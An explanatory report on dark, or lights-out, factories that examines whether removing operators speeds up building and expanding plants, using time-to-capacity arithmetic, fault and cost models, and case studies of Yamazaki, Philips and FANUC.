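# Dark factories and the speed of automated production

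## What a dark factory is and what "faster" can mean

A dark factory, or lights-out factory, is a plant, or part of one, that runs production for a stated period with no operators present. Operators are the workers who run or load machines or assemble products on the production line. The factory is called dark because machines need no lighting. It can also do without heating and air-conditioning for people's comfort, according to *What is and why operate a lights out factory*, a guide from the British engineering research organisation TWI. The best-known examples are in Japan, where the automation company FANUC uses robots to build robots in plants that can run unattended for up to 30 days, by an estimate in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). More recently, Chinese makers of phones, cars, air conditioners and machine tools have opened or converted plants that are also called dark factories.

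Removing operators saves wages and lets machines run through the night. It is much less obvious whether doing so also makes a factory quicker to build or expand.

The question matters because some forecasts of AI-driven growth assume that robots will soon build factories and more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using existing American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, leave robots that build robots out of their estimates, but expect them to shorten the timelines eventually. Dark factories, which already run without operators, offer a partial test of these forecasts. If removing people from the production floor speeds up the building and expansion of factories,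 these plants should show some sign of it. The test is partial because dark factories replace only operators, while the forecasts depend on machines that also replace builders and installers.

### A matter of degree

Very few plants are dark everywhere and all the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats the lights-out factory as the end point of a long development, when no one is regularly stationed on the factory floor. *Lights-out factory*, a page from Siemens, which sells factory software, describes lights-out cells (small groups of machines) as more common than whole lights-out factories. *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026), from the consultancy Roland Berger, reports fully automated shifts in selected areas of leading plants but still calls the lights-out factory an aspiration for most manufacturers.

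The mildest version of a dark factory is an unmanned night shift. According to TWI, companies began by loading their machines at the end of the day and leaving them to finish the job. They then added automatic feeding so the machines could keep running after the first load ran out. Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic actuators and valves, had been working this way for 18 years when Machine Design described it. During the day, staff set up the computer-controlled lathes and check that they make good parts. The lathes then run all night and all weekend. Magazines feed them metal bar, robots collect the finished parts, and cameras check the dimensions. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside. Operators watch a dashboard on their phones and decide whether to drive to the plant when there is a fault. They usually stay home if the lathe has only two hours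 of material left.

A longer unattended period takes more preparation. The German company MTU Aero Engines built a line for turbine parts that can run unattended for 66 hours, enough to cover a weekend. Weidemann (2022) describes the line in *Automated airfoil production paves way to the smart factory*, an article in MTU's own magazine. A robot clamps each blank and loads it into one of five machine tools. While the machines work, the same robot prepares the next parts and tools. Employees still fill the racks with blanks. They also mount and remove the grinding wheels by hand, which matters because grinding makes up 95% of the work steps. After the line finishes a part, people process it further.

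At Shenyang Machine Tool, in north-eastern China, whole workshops are dark inside a plant that still has staff. *老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (Zou 邹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a hall with more than ten large machining centres. Rail-guided carts bring workpieces to the machines, and the finished pieces then go through cleaning, storage and inspection. A night inspector monitors spindle condition, temperatures and energy use on screens in a room at the side of the hall. Before the conversion, one worker could look after at most two machines and had to load them by hand. The company began its wider modernisation programme in 2021 and now has three such workshops.

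Some sites go further and run an entire process from a distance. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, also for Xinhua, Wu 武 and Hong 洪 (2026) visited the steelmaker Ansteel's ore-processing plant. Staff control it from a centre two kilometres away, while robots inspect and clean around two large ball mills, the rotating drums that grind the ore. Ore is a bulk material that goes through the same steps every day, so it is probably much easier to automate than a product with many parts. Roland Berger identifies assembly as the bottleneck for most manufacturers, because products vary and cables, tubes and packaging bend when a machine grips them. Humanoid robots have not yet removed that obstacle. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the head of a company that makes sewing robots says they handle individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without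 people.

Companies and journalists apply the label loosely. The Star's *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (2025) calls a plant run by the phone maker Xiaomi a dark factory, whereas Roland Berger calls Xiaomi's Beijing plant "nearly fully automated". *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that a Chang'an car plant earned the name because it could "theoretically" operate without human labour, which leaves open how many people work there. A claim about a dark factory is informative only if it specifies which part of the plant is dark and how many hours that part runs unattended.

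### Who still works there, or for it

*Physical AI* makes the point that lights-out operation moves human work elsewhere, into supervision, maintenance and the handling of exceptions, and that the cost of this work then becomes one of the main economic variables. The list of people on whom a dark factory depends is fairly long:

- Maintenance staff repair the machines and replace worn parts. In 2023 Fabco-Air was linking its machines to software meant to alert the maintenance crew when one of them fails at night.
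- Supervisors watch the process from a monitoring room, a control centre or a phone.
- Loaders and setters bring in material, change tools and switch the line to another product. MTU's new line cut the time for such a changeover from seven or eight hours to 15 minutes, though people still do some of the work.
- Quality inspectors check what comes off the line. Wikipedia's *Lights out (manufacturing)* describes a Philips razor plant in the Netherlands with 128 robots and nine quality workers.
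- Engineers design the process and write the machine programs. MTU's own staff programmed the machine tools and developed the clamping station.
- Installers and systems integrators connect the equipment and make it work together. Athena 3D, an Arizona 3D-printing company, hired an integrator to build a robot cell that swaps print beds overnight.
- Builders put up the plant. Denain and Rivière put the construction workforce of one Tesla "Gigafactory" at about 2,000 people.
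- Suppliers' workers make the parts, the materials and the production machinery itself.

Denain and Rivière estimate that running a car plant takes two to three times as many people as building it. But when a new plant opens depends mainly on the builders, the installers and the companies that make its machines, and a dark factory still needs all of them.

### Several different speeds

Reports on dark factories often express speed as cycle time, the interval between one finished unit and the next on a running line. China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026) describes an unmanned line that makes an air conditioner every seven seconds. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give 60 seconds per car for the Chang'an plant. These figures don't include the time it took to build the plant, which could be one year or five.

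Yearly output depends on operating hours as well as cycle time. A line with a seven-second cycle makes about 514 units an hour. At that speed, it makes roughly 1.1 million units a year if it runs 40 hours a week, and 4.5 million if it never stops.

Speeding up one station also may not speed up the whole line. Xinhua reports that a robot called the G2, which taps holes in seat-belt components, cut the time per piece from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. At that speed, the station can handle about 40% more pieces an hour. The line's output rises by that much only if this station was the slowest and all the others can match its new pace.

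The remaining speeds are measured in months. Construction time is the time from groundbreaking to a finished building. Equipment lead time is the time between ordering a machine and receiving it. Commissioning means installing, connecting, programming and testing the equipment until it makes acceptable products. Ramp-up is the period from the first saleable unit to the planned rate of output. The last speed is how long a company that already has a plant takes to add another line or a second plant. It matters most to forecasts of rapid growth, because an economy of robot-built factories would have to repeat that step many times.

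### Time to capacity as a sum

Time to capacity is the whole interval from the decision to build to the planned rate of output. If every stage waited for the one before it, the total would simply be the sum of site and permits, building, equipment lead time, commissioning and ramp-up. In practice companies overlap the stages, and above all they order machines before the building is ready. For a company that places its orders on the day the permits arrive, and starts commissioning when both the hall and the machines are there, the sum becomes

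T = P + max(B, E) + C + D + R

where P is the time for site and permits, B the construction time, E the equipment lead time, C commissioning and R ramp-up. D is any delay in which a finished line stands idle because its operators are not yet hired and trained. Of B and E, only the longer one counts.

According to Binder's more technical companion piece, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), most factories take one to two years to build, and the fastest recent projects about six months. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, while specialised machines can take more than a year.

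Operators directly affect D and part of R, the ramp-up time. D is often zero. Denain and Rivière expect that most factory jobs would need no advanced skills, so companies could train people during the year or so it takes to build the plant. Operators add to R because new ones work slowly at first and a company may wait for the day shift to settle in before adding a night shift. The rest of ramp-up is spent on machine faults, unstable processes and supplies that arrive late or out of tolerance, and these problems remain in a factory without operators. Permits, building, equipment lead time and commissioning do not depend on operators.

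Automation can also indirectly shorten or lengthen the time it takes to set up a factory. MTU says its automated line takes up a third of the space that conventional production needed, and a smaller hall may be quicker to build. But ordering, connecting and testing the robots, conveyors and cameras that replace operators takes extra time.

### An invented 24-month project

Suppose a company decides to build a gearbox plant. The figures here are made up but lie within the ranges above. Permits take four months. Construction then takes nine months, while the slowest machines take ten to arrive. Commissioning takes four months and ramp-up six. The company recruits and trains its operators during installation, so this adds no time. The total is 4 + 10 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 24 months.

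Now the company removes the operators and changes nothing else. In this example, it had spent two of the six months of ramp-up training operators at their stations and staffing the night shift.

| Stage | With operators (months) | Without operators (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Building | 4–13 | 4–13 |
| Equipment lead time | 4–14 | 4–14 |
| Hiring and training | 13–18 | none |
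| Commissioning | 14–18 | 14–18 |
| Ramp-up | 18–24 | 18–22 |
| Planned output reached | 24 | 22 |

Removing operators cuts five months of hiring and training from the plan, but this saves no time because that work ran alongside commissioning. The only time saved is two months of ramp-up, or about 8% of the project. If the additional robots need two more months of commissioning, the plant is back at 24 months. An extra two months is plausible. MTU's line entered its final project stage in July 2021, and the company planned full operation for the end of 2022, about a year and a half later. Removing operators could not eliminate ramp-up entirely, but even if it did, the gearbox plant would still need 18 months.

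The result changes where workers are scarce and hiring delays the project. A dark factory can then reach capacity noticeably sooner than a staffed one. If the company builds in a town with few machinists and its operators are ready three months after commissioning ends, D is three and the staffed plant takes 27 months to reach capacity. Without operators, the plant takes 22 months, five months less.

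Expansion looks much the same. If the hall has room for a second line and the permits already cover it, the company skips four months of permits and nine of construction. But it still has to wait ten months for machines, and then commission the line and ramp it up, which takes 20 months with operators and 18 without. The second line comes only four months sooner than the first did, because the first line's construction took place while the company was waiting for machines, so skipping it saves no time.

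## What running without operators changes: hours, output and cost

Removing operators does little to start production sooner, but it can change a great deal once a plant is running. A company's gain depends on how long a line can run unattended and how many hours it already ran with operators.

### How a line runs through the night

Most unattended running happens in machining, where computer-controlled tools cut metal parts. Companies usually do it with a flexible manufacturing system. Darrow (1986), in *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations*, written for the US National Bureau of Standards, defines this as two or more general-purpose machine tools that automated transport links together and a host computer supervises. A night on such a system goes roughly like this:

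1. Before going home, the day crew clamps raw castings onto pallets, standard plates that fit every machine in the system, and puts the pallets in a queue. The machine-tool maker Mori Seiki had a 14-station queue at its plant in Iga, Japan.
2. When a machine becomes free, a cart or robot brings it the next pallet, and the computer sends it the matching cutting program. Mitsubishi Electric's *Factory Automation* describes a line that downloads these programs on a schedule, so the machines don't stop to wait for them.
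3. The machine takes its tools from a magazine, which held 120 at one Japanese plant in Darrow's survey. Sensors pick up the sound or force of cutting, which changes as a tool wears. The machine can then cut more slowly or switch to a spare.
4. A probe or camera measures the part. At Fabco-Air, according to Machine Design, the measurements go back to the controller, which shifts the tool slightly to make up for wear.
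5. The finished part goes into a store. Parts waiting between machines act as a buffer, so that when one machine stops, the next still has work. At Niigata Engineering's diesel-engine works, the computer also sent parts to other machines after a breakdown.
6. In the morning the crew unloads the finished parts, changes worn tools, repairs whatever stopped and fills the queue again.

An unattended run can last only as long as the queue of parts waiting to be processed. Each month, one line at Yamazaki (now Yamazaki Mazak), a Japanese machine-tool maker, made 800 headstocks, the heavy castings that hold a machine's spindle. Over 25 working days, that is 32 a day, so an eight-hour night needed about 11 castings. The Chinese air-conditioner line with a seven-second cycle would finish more than 4,100 units in the same time, and every unit needs many components. This is probably one reason machining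 shops ran dark long before assembly plants tried to.

Feeding an assembly line automatically takes more equipment. *Automation Profiles* (Sprovieri, 2012) describes how Philips does it at its shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands. A hopper drops a few loose parts onto a tray, which shakes to spread them out. A camera finds the parts that lie the right way up, and a robot picks them off. When none are left, the cycle repeats. To switch to another shaver, staff pour in different parts and change the vision program. The plant makes about 600 models, and the mix changes almost daily.

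### What ends an unattended run

An unattended run ends when raw parts or sharp tools run out, the store for finished parts fills up, metal chips pile up, or a fault occurs that the machines cannot clear. In Wheeler's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2015), an engineer at the American integrator Midwest Engineering Systems calls a good chip-removal system the one thing unattended machining cannot do without. The machine-tool maker Okuma automated chip and cutting-oil collection at a plant that can run unmanned for up to 72 hours, according to Seisanzai Japan (2019). *Direct input and output system* gives automatic material handling as much weight as the robots in FANUC's 720-hour runs.

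Faults are harder to plan for. At Yamazaki's plant in Oguchi, robots tried to correct a defect first, and the computer shut down the line if they failed, a technician told Hazelhurst (*Japan builds factory with no workers*, 1981). At the company's Kentucky plant, a machine that could not clear a fault stayed off until morning (*Employees Exit but Work Goes On*, Los Angeles Times, 1985). At first, Fabco-Air fitted each machine with an automatic dialler that woke an employee to drive in and restart it.

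A simple model shows why long runs demand such reliable equipment. Suppose faults occur at random, on average once every *m* running hours, and nobody comes in to fix them. In an unattended stretch of *H* hours, the line then runs on average for

m × (1 − e^(−H/m)) hours.

If the line averages 40 hours between faults, an eight-hour night yields about 7.3 hours of production, but a 64-hour weekend yields only about 32. To get 60 hours out of that weekend, the line would have to average about 490 hours between faults, or nearly three weeks of continuous running.

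Long lines make this worse. If ten stations in a row each fail once every 400 hours, the line will stop every 40 hours unless there are buffers between them. Instead of one long line, Philips uses nine short ones at Drachten, each with five to eight cells that work independently and that staff can disconnect one at a time.

Bad parts are a problem too, because nobody is there to notice them. Midwest Engineering Systems requires a process capability index above 1.67 before it judges a machine fit for continuous running. At 1.67, the nearest tolerance limit is five standard deviations from the average part, and a stable process with normally distributed errors makes fewer than one bad part in a million. The firm also analyses what could fail and how parts flow in and out.

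### The arithmetic of hours

A week has 168 hours, which puts a ceiling on what longer running can add.

| Hours a week before | Largest possible rise in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.2 times | 2.1 |
| 80 | 2.1 times | 1.1 |
| 120 | 1.4 times | 0.5 |
| 168 | none | 0 |

Real plants run for less than the full 168 hours in a week. Mori Seiki scheduled its Iga line for 22 full days a month, with three workers on the first shift and nobody on the other two. Darrow gives the line's machine utilisation as 93%. If that means 93% of scheduled time, the machines worked about 113 hours in an average week, or 2.8 times a 40-hour week. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a small machining company in Leicester ran 20 hours a day, seven days a week, or 140 hours in total. An operator set up the machines at six in the evening, checked them at nine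 and left them alone until seven the next morning.

Many factories have much less to gain, because they already employ night crews. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, a 1988 study by Tchijov and Sheinin for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, covers 394 systems. Among those with data on working hours, more than 60% ran three shifts a day. Yet only 44 systems were reported to run unmanned at all, 41 of them for one shift or half a shift. Some companies may not have reported unmanned running, but most of the long hours evidently came from people working nights.

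In the second part of *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, Tchijov and Alabian (1988) report that systems costing under $4 million ran an average of 2.5 shifts a day, and more expensive ones 2.7. Going from 2.5 shifts to three adds 20% to operating time. Machining time also fell by a factor of only about 1.3 compared with conventional machines.

Running one department for longer, like speeding up one station on a line, may not raise the output of the whole plant. Freitas and Merkle report that the American machine-tool maker Haas runs two shifts in its machine shop, the second nearly dark, and only one in assembly. The dark shift lets Haas make its parts with fewer machine tools, but assembly may still limit the number of finished products.

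Even where the whole gain reaches the customer, it is a level effect, a one-time rise in output, because hours cannot rise beyond 168 a week. Take a company that grows by 5% a year and moves from 80 hours to 168. Its output rises 2.1 times, which is worth about 15 years of its usual growth. After that it needs more machines or faster ones, just as before. (If the machines make more machines, longer hours also speed up the growth of the stock, but the hours themselves can still rise only once.)

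Yamazaki's Kentucky plant has grown more than longer running hours alone could explain. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Advanced technology drives 40 years of manufacturing*, it made about 20 machines a month when it installed its first flexible system, and later had five buildings and capacity for 200 a month, ten times as many. Even going from 40 hours a week to all 168 would have multiplied output by only 4.2.

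### What it costs and when it pays

Running without operators saves wages, which are only part of a product's cost. When the Japanese engine maker Yanmar automated a cylinder-head line in 1972, the number of workers fell from 12 to one and costs fell by 23%, according to Darrow. Materials, machinery and overheads presumably made up most of the remaining cost.

A company has to weigh the wages it saves against the price of robots, pallets, sensors and storage, and of the engineering to make them work together. Tchijov and Alabian add retraining, greater sensitivity to breakdowns and high costs while the company is still learning. Maintenance increases because there is more equipment. Scrap can rise or fall. Robots make fewer handling mistakes, but an unattended machine with a chipped tool may spoil a whole batch if its sensors miss the problem. Running machines longer also saves money because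 the plant needs fewer of them and less floor space.

Turning off the lights saves very little. If the lamps in a hall of 1,000 square metres draw ten watts per square metre, they use 80 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour night, which costs about $10 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than one operator costs per hour in most rich countries. Heating can cost more than lighting, depending on the climate. A plant that used to close at night saves nothing on either by running without operators during those hours.

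Whether unattended running pays depends heavily on what would otherwise happen at night. In an example with invented figures, a group of machines earns $150 an hour after materials, tools and power. Running it unattended for eight hours on 250 nights a year requires $400,000 of equipment and engineering. The alternative is a night shift of two operators, who cost $60,000 each. Faults occur every 40 hours on average, as in the earlier example, so the unattended machines run 7.25 hours a night.

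| Yearly gain or loss | Replacing a night shift | Using an idle night |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | +$120,000 | 0 |
| Production | −$28,000 | +$272,000 |
| Maintenance | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Scrap | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Light and heat | +$5,000 | 0 |
| Total | +$62,000 | +$237,000 |
| Years to recover $400,000 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

Filling an idle night is worthwhile only if customers want the extra parts. Even then, it is a much better opportunity only when the company cannot find night workers. If it can, two operators would bring in $175,000 a year with no investment, and unattended running would add the same $62,000 to that. Midwest Engineering Systems considers a project less attractive if it takes more than two years to pay for itself. The equipment here would have to replace more than four operators to meet that limit.

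Sellers of automation tend to give more favourable examples. In *Skilled work, without the worker*, Markoff (2012) reports an Atlanta consulting firm's example of a $250,000 system that replaces two operators, each earning $50,000 a year, and saves $3.5 million over 15 years. At that pay, the operators' wages would total $1.5 million. The other $2 million has to come from higher productivity or rising pay, so more than half of the savings depends on unstated assumptions.

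Tchijov and Sheinin had payback times for 44 flexible systems, most of them between two and four years. They suspected the true times were somewhat longer, because companies seldom report failures and most of the systems were too new to have paid for themselves.

### Yamazaki in the early 1980s

Yamazaki's system at Oguchi, installed in 1981, made parts for the company's own machine tools. Managers told Hazelhurst that six people worked the first shift and six the second, including four computer technicians. Everybody went home at midnight, and the plant ran unattended for eight hours. The managers said a conventional factory would need 250 workers on each shift. Darrow's records fit the figure of six workers per shift, with a crew of two on a line of eight machines and a crew of four on a line of ten.

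Yamazaki, which was offering to build unmanned factories for about $20 million each, estimated the figure of 250 workers itself, for a hypothetical plant. Even if the estimate is taken at face value, nearly all of the labour saving came on the staffed shifts, where the number of workers fell from 250 to six. Running the night shift without workers saved six more. That shift added eight hours to a sixteen-hour day, which raised running time by half.

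Output is less certain. Darrow lists 1,450 parts a month for the two Oguchi lines together, or 17,400 a year. The survey also lists two Yamazaki lines under Aichi, Oguchi's prefecture, with the same numbers of machines but only 12,144 parts a year. These are probably the same lines, entered twice from different articles. The Aichi entries give a payback time of two and a half years. Neither pair of entries includes the output of an older plant for comparison.

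There is a comparison for the machines, though. Yamazaki needed 75% fewer of them for its headstocks, so each one did the work of four. If the conventional shop would have run two shifts, the third shift explains a factor of only 1.5. The remaining factor of about 2.7 must have come from other improvements, such as shorter set-ups and machines that combine several operations. Darrow's entries for other Japanese plants point the same way:

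| Plant | Workers | Machines | Unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori Seiki, Iga (1982) | 3 on the first shift | 13 instead of 54 | two shifts of three |
| Okuma, Oguchi (1982) | 60% labour saving | no comparison | one shift of three |
| Toshiba Tungaloy (1980) | 16 instead of 70 | 6 instead of 50 | night shift |

At Toshiba Tungaloy, which made cutting tools, each machine replaced more than eight others. Going from a 40-hour week to running around the clock would explain at most about half of that gain. The time from order to delivery fell from 16 weeks to four. Darrow took these figures from published articles rather than plant visits, and Yamazaki, Mori Seiki and Okuma all sold the kind of equipment they described, so the results are more likely to be flattering than typical.

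The buildings were empty or almost empty. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a Yamazaki plant at midnight where machines milled eight-ton castings and the only worker was a watchman with a flashlight. In Kentucky, the dark shift covered the machine shop, and the company kept people for intricate jobs that machines could not do.

### Philips at Drachten

The Philips shaver plant, often listed as a dark factory, has people on the floor around the clock. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, writes that robots outnumber the plant's nine production workers by more than 14 to one. Markoff, who reported from the plant, counted 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift. Tilley's figure may cover only one group of workers, such as the nine quality workers in Wikipedia's account. Markoff's figure is the better guide to how many people the plant needs.

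Philips also makes shavers in Zhuhai, China, where hundreds of workers assembled them by hand when Markoff was writing. Drachten had about a tenth as many workers per shift, but it also makes fewer shavers. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* gives annual output as close to eight million for Drachten and 20 million for the Chinese plant. If the staffing ratio still held when the plants reached those volumes, and both worked the same shifts, output per assembly worker was about four times as high at Drachten as in Zhuhai. The comparison is also rough because Drachten's shavers have three heads and the Chinese ones have two.

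Drachten has 1,500 employees, according to the same article. Several dozen people per shift add up to a few hundred at most, so most of the employees must work away from the automated lines. The number of robots has also grown, to about 200 according to a press release from Omron (2017), a maker of industrial automation.

These accounts show that the Drachten plant already runs three shifts a day, 365 days a year. If Philips took the last few dozen people off the floor, it would save their wages but gain no extra hours of production. None of the accounts gives the plant's output before the robots arrived, so they cannot show whether automation raised it.

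## FANUC's robot-building plants since 1981

FANUC is a better test of fast expansion than Philips because it uses its own industrial robots to make more of them. The robots also make the motors that drive them and the computerised numerical controls (CNCs) that steer machine tools. FANUC has used its robots this way since 1981, longer than any other company.

### The plan

The idea predates the plant, as Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing" from 1973 to 1976. Freitas and Merkle report that the study described a factory that would run around the clock with a crew of ten, make about 2,000 different parts and replace a conventional plant of about 750 workers. Its goals included "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". A seven-year national research programme followed, with a budget of 12 billion yen,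 or about $57 million.

Freitas and Merkle also describe a "bootstrapping" effect that such a factory might set off. Robots should be cheaper if robots make them. Cheaper robots have more uses, so companies buy more of them, and the extra demand funds further automation, which lowers prices again. Each round needs new customers, but companies don't have to build factories any faster than before.

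In September 1980 FANUC, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, announced a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka in Yamanashi Prefecture, where robots would make other robots. The company planned to open it that November, and it started work in January 1981. FANUC expected about $70 million of robots and electronic equipment in the first year, with 100 staff. Within five years it wanted $300 million of output with 200 staff, and it meant to use some of the plant's own robots to get there. That works out at a doubling time of

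5 × ln 2 / ln(300/70) ≈ 2.4 years.

The plan was to double the workforce and raise output per worker from $0.7 million to $1.5 million, which would have increased output by about 34% a year. Each change contributed a factor of about two, so only about half of the planned growth depended on replacing people.

### What the first plant did

Freitas and Merkle write that robots at the plant made other robots virtually without human intervention, and that it ran one or two shifts out of three with nobody there. But according to Sun and Salamie's company history, *Fanuc Ltd*, robots and machine tools made only the parts, while the 100 employees maintained the robots and assembled the finished products. A conventional plant would have needed 500 people, so FANUC had cut the workforce by 80%, compared with the 99% cut hoped for in the ministry's study.

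Seiuemon Inaba, who ran the company, said in 1981 that he dreamed of having a robot within four years that would help assemble the robot-made parts. By 1983 FANUC had a new factory in which a large number of robots assembled motors (Hartley, 1983, *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*). *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS*, also from 1983, describes robots that both loaded the machine tools and assembled the servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints. FANUC probably started with motors because they have far fewer parts than a robot and no long cables to thread through an arm. Inaba also adopted the German slogan *Weniger Teile* ("fewer parts"), since a product with fewer parts is easier for a machine to assemble.

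No published figure shows whether the plant reached $300 million in its fifth year, but market conditions made that less likely. Sun and Salamie report that sales of automation equipment dropped substantially in the mid-1980s. General Motors, FANUC's partner and largest customer in the United States, cut back on robots, and a strong yen made Japanese products more expensive abroad.

By the early 1990s FANUC had a "lights out" plant that could make 1,000 robots a month. At an average price of $25,000, 12,000 robots a year would be worth $300 million. FANUC may therefore have reached its planned output, but perhaps in ten years rather than five, and only if it sold about as many robots as it could make.

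### The report that the plant failed

Freitas and Merkle add that the 1981 plant was an economic failure, and that FANUC eventually shut it and revived it in April 1998. They rely on one author, Tihamer Toth-Fejel, for the failure and the closure, and FANUC's history fits this account poorly. The company kept a healthy profit margin through the slump of the 1980s and went on expanding. In the early 1990s other Japanese robot makers moved production to the United States, but FANUC stayed in Japan. Sun and Salamie give the low costs of the lights-out plant as one of two reasons it stayed, and an unprofitable plant is unlikely to have kept it there.

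FANUC could still have closed the original building and moved the work to a newer one, or closed it between the mid-1990s and 1998. But the description of the 1998 plant suggests that FANUC was introducing automatic assembly late rather than reviving a failed factory. In that plant, a single two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct position errors. Elsewhere in the building, an automated warehouse fed parts to the assembly of larger robots. Inaba had wanted automatic assembly by 1985, but people had done this work in the first plant. The claim of outright failure remains unconfirmed.

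### Fifty robots a day for thirty days

The claim that FANUC's plants can run unattended for 30 days is usually paired with the claim that robots there build about 50 robots every 24 hours. Both go back to *Fade to Black*, a 2003 article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield in the magazine Business 2.0. The American trade association AMT repeated both numbers as current fact in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021).

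The 30 days almost certainly come from machining. Thirty days are 720 hours, and 720 hours is the figure FANUC gave for its Robot Cell, a group of machine tools that robots load and unload. Interempresas' *FANUC dyed yellow technology*, a Spanish trade report from the 2000s, describes it as the third generation of a system that FANUC had been developing for 20 years:

- In the 1980s, a store of pallets with castings already clamped to them let the machines run for 24 hours.
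- In the 1990s, a taller store with many more pallets extended this to 72 hours. But the longer the machines ran, the more castings people had to clamp beforehand, so labour and equipment costs rose too.
- In the Robot Cell, a robot does the clamping. A camera finds a casting lying at random on a pallet, and a motorised hand adjusts its grip to the casting's size and weight. A second sensor measures how the casting sits in the hand, and the robot then presses it into place with a controlled force.

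The third step removed the limit set by the day crew's preparation. FANUC began production at a plant with these capabilities in its home village, Oshino, in the summer of 2002, according to Sun and Salamie, not in 2001, as AMT states. FANUC was more cautious in what it offered customers. It announced a cell for 72 hours of unmanned machining in June 2002 and a system that could machine around the clock for seven days in March 2003, according to Freitas and Merkle.

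In the simple fault model used above for nights and weekends, a cell must average about 3,350 hours, or more than four months of continuous running, between faults that need a person if it is to produce for 90% of a 720-hour run. FANUC describes one way to reduce such faults in *Tsukuba Machining Factory*. When a vision sensor there fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step instead of stopping, so a common fault no longer needs anyone to come. The accounts of the 720-hour system, including *Direct input and output system*, present 720 hours as what the equipment can do and don't describe a month in which nobody went in.

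The figure of 50 robots a day refers to assembly. That is 1,500 a month, consistent with Interempresas, which gives total output in the 2000s as 2,500 a month and says that robots built many of them. Neither Interempresas nor Sun and Salamie describes a hall that assembled 1,500 robots in a month with nobody inside, although the figure could be read that way. FANUC later had capacity for 11,000 robots a month, or more than 360 a day.

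Interempresas also reports that robots could make a small robot in three hours. If a robot could assemble a copy of itself in that time, and every copy did the same, the number of robots would double every three hours for as long as the parts lasted. FANUC's capacity grew from 1,000 robots a month in the early 1990s to 11,000 in 2018, doubling about every seven and a half years. Assembly time had very little to do with how fast capacity grew.

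### The people who remain

In the 2000s FANUC's factories had 1,180 robots and about 400 production employees, while more than 600 people worked in research and development. Thirteen machining lines ran without people. FANUC's robots helped make more robots, but the machine tools in the same plant were from Mazak, Makino, Hitachi Seiki and DMG, so the company was buying much of the equipment that made its robot parts.

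FANUC's current description of its plants, *Introduction of Factories*, shows large differences between processes:

| Product or process | What machines do | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Servo amplifiers | All assembly and testing | None mentioned |
| Machined parts | Long unmanned runs, including nights and weekends | Some inspection |
| Robots | Transport to the test area, testing | Assembly not described as automatic |
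| Small machining centres | Assembly of tool changers | Spindle assembly, alongside robots |
| Moulding and wire-cutting machines | Lifting and holding of heavy parts | Assembly, together with robots |

The inspection entry comes from the Tsukuba plant, where FANUC still finds it difficult to automate visual checks and screw checks. The plant also controls temperature and humidity to protect its workers from heatstroke. FANUC's stated aim for its newest sheet-metal plant is "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff". FANUC has more than 40 years' experience of unattended running, the most of any company. In October 2024 it told investors that it meant to run its factories for longer without people, as a way to raise profits (*Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results*, 2024).

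### How fast FANUC expanded

FANUC has steadily added plants and production lines. The table lists the dates for which some information about timing or capacity is also available. Entries marked "due" are plans.

| Plant | Dates | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet metal, building 1 | Opened 2000 | FANUC's first attempt at full automation of cabinets |
| Sheet metal, building 2 | Opened 2011 | No figure |
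| Sheet metal, building 3 | Opened 2016 | 25% increase |
| Mibu, controls and motors | Land bought September 2014 (probably); buildings due April 2016; partial production due October 2016 | 10,000 CNCs, 60,000 servo motors and 35,000 amplifiers a month |
| Mibu, lasers | Opened November 2017 | 100 units a month, 400 expected in two to three years |
| New robot plant | Announced April 2017; due August 2018 | From 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month |
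| Sheet metal, building 1 renewed | Opened 2022 | 40% more than building 3 |
| Motor parts | Two plants merged into a new one, June 2024 | Higher, no figure |
| Michigan | Announced March 2026; due late 2027 | Space for possible robot production |

The sheet-metal buildings, which make cabinets for robot controllers, are the most instructive, because FANUC set up the same automated process in them four times. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* explains what changed. In building 1, short stoppages and inefficient handling wasted time. For building 2, engineers redesigned the layout, put buffers between machines and gave the robots cameras. Building 3 was about the same size but had 25% more capacity, with more compact equipment and extra checks on bends and welds. When FANUC renewed building 1, it added cutting machines, brought the welding together and shortened the bending cycle by more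 than 10% without extra bending equipment.

If the 25% refers to building 2, the last two steps together multiplied capacity by 1.25 × 1.40 = 1.75, which is growth of about 5% a year from 2011 to 2022. None of this growth can have come from taking operators out of cutting, bending, welding and painting, because FANUC had automated those processes in 2000. The engineers found and removed bottlenecks, as they would in a staffed plant, and they had to wait between five and eleven years to apply the lessons from one building to the next.

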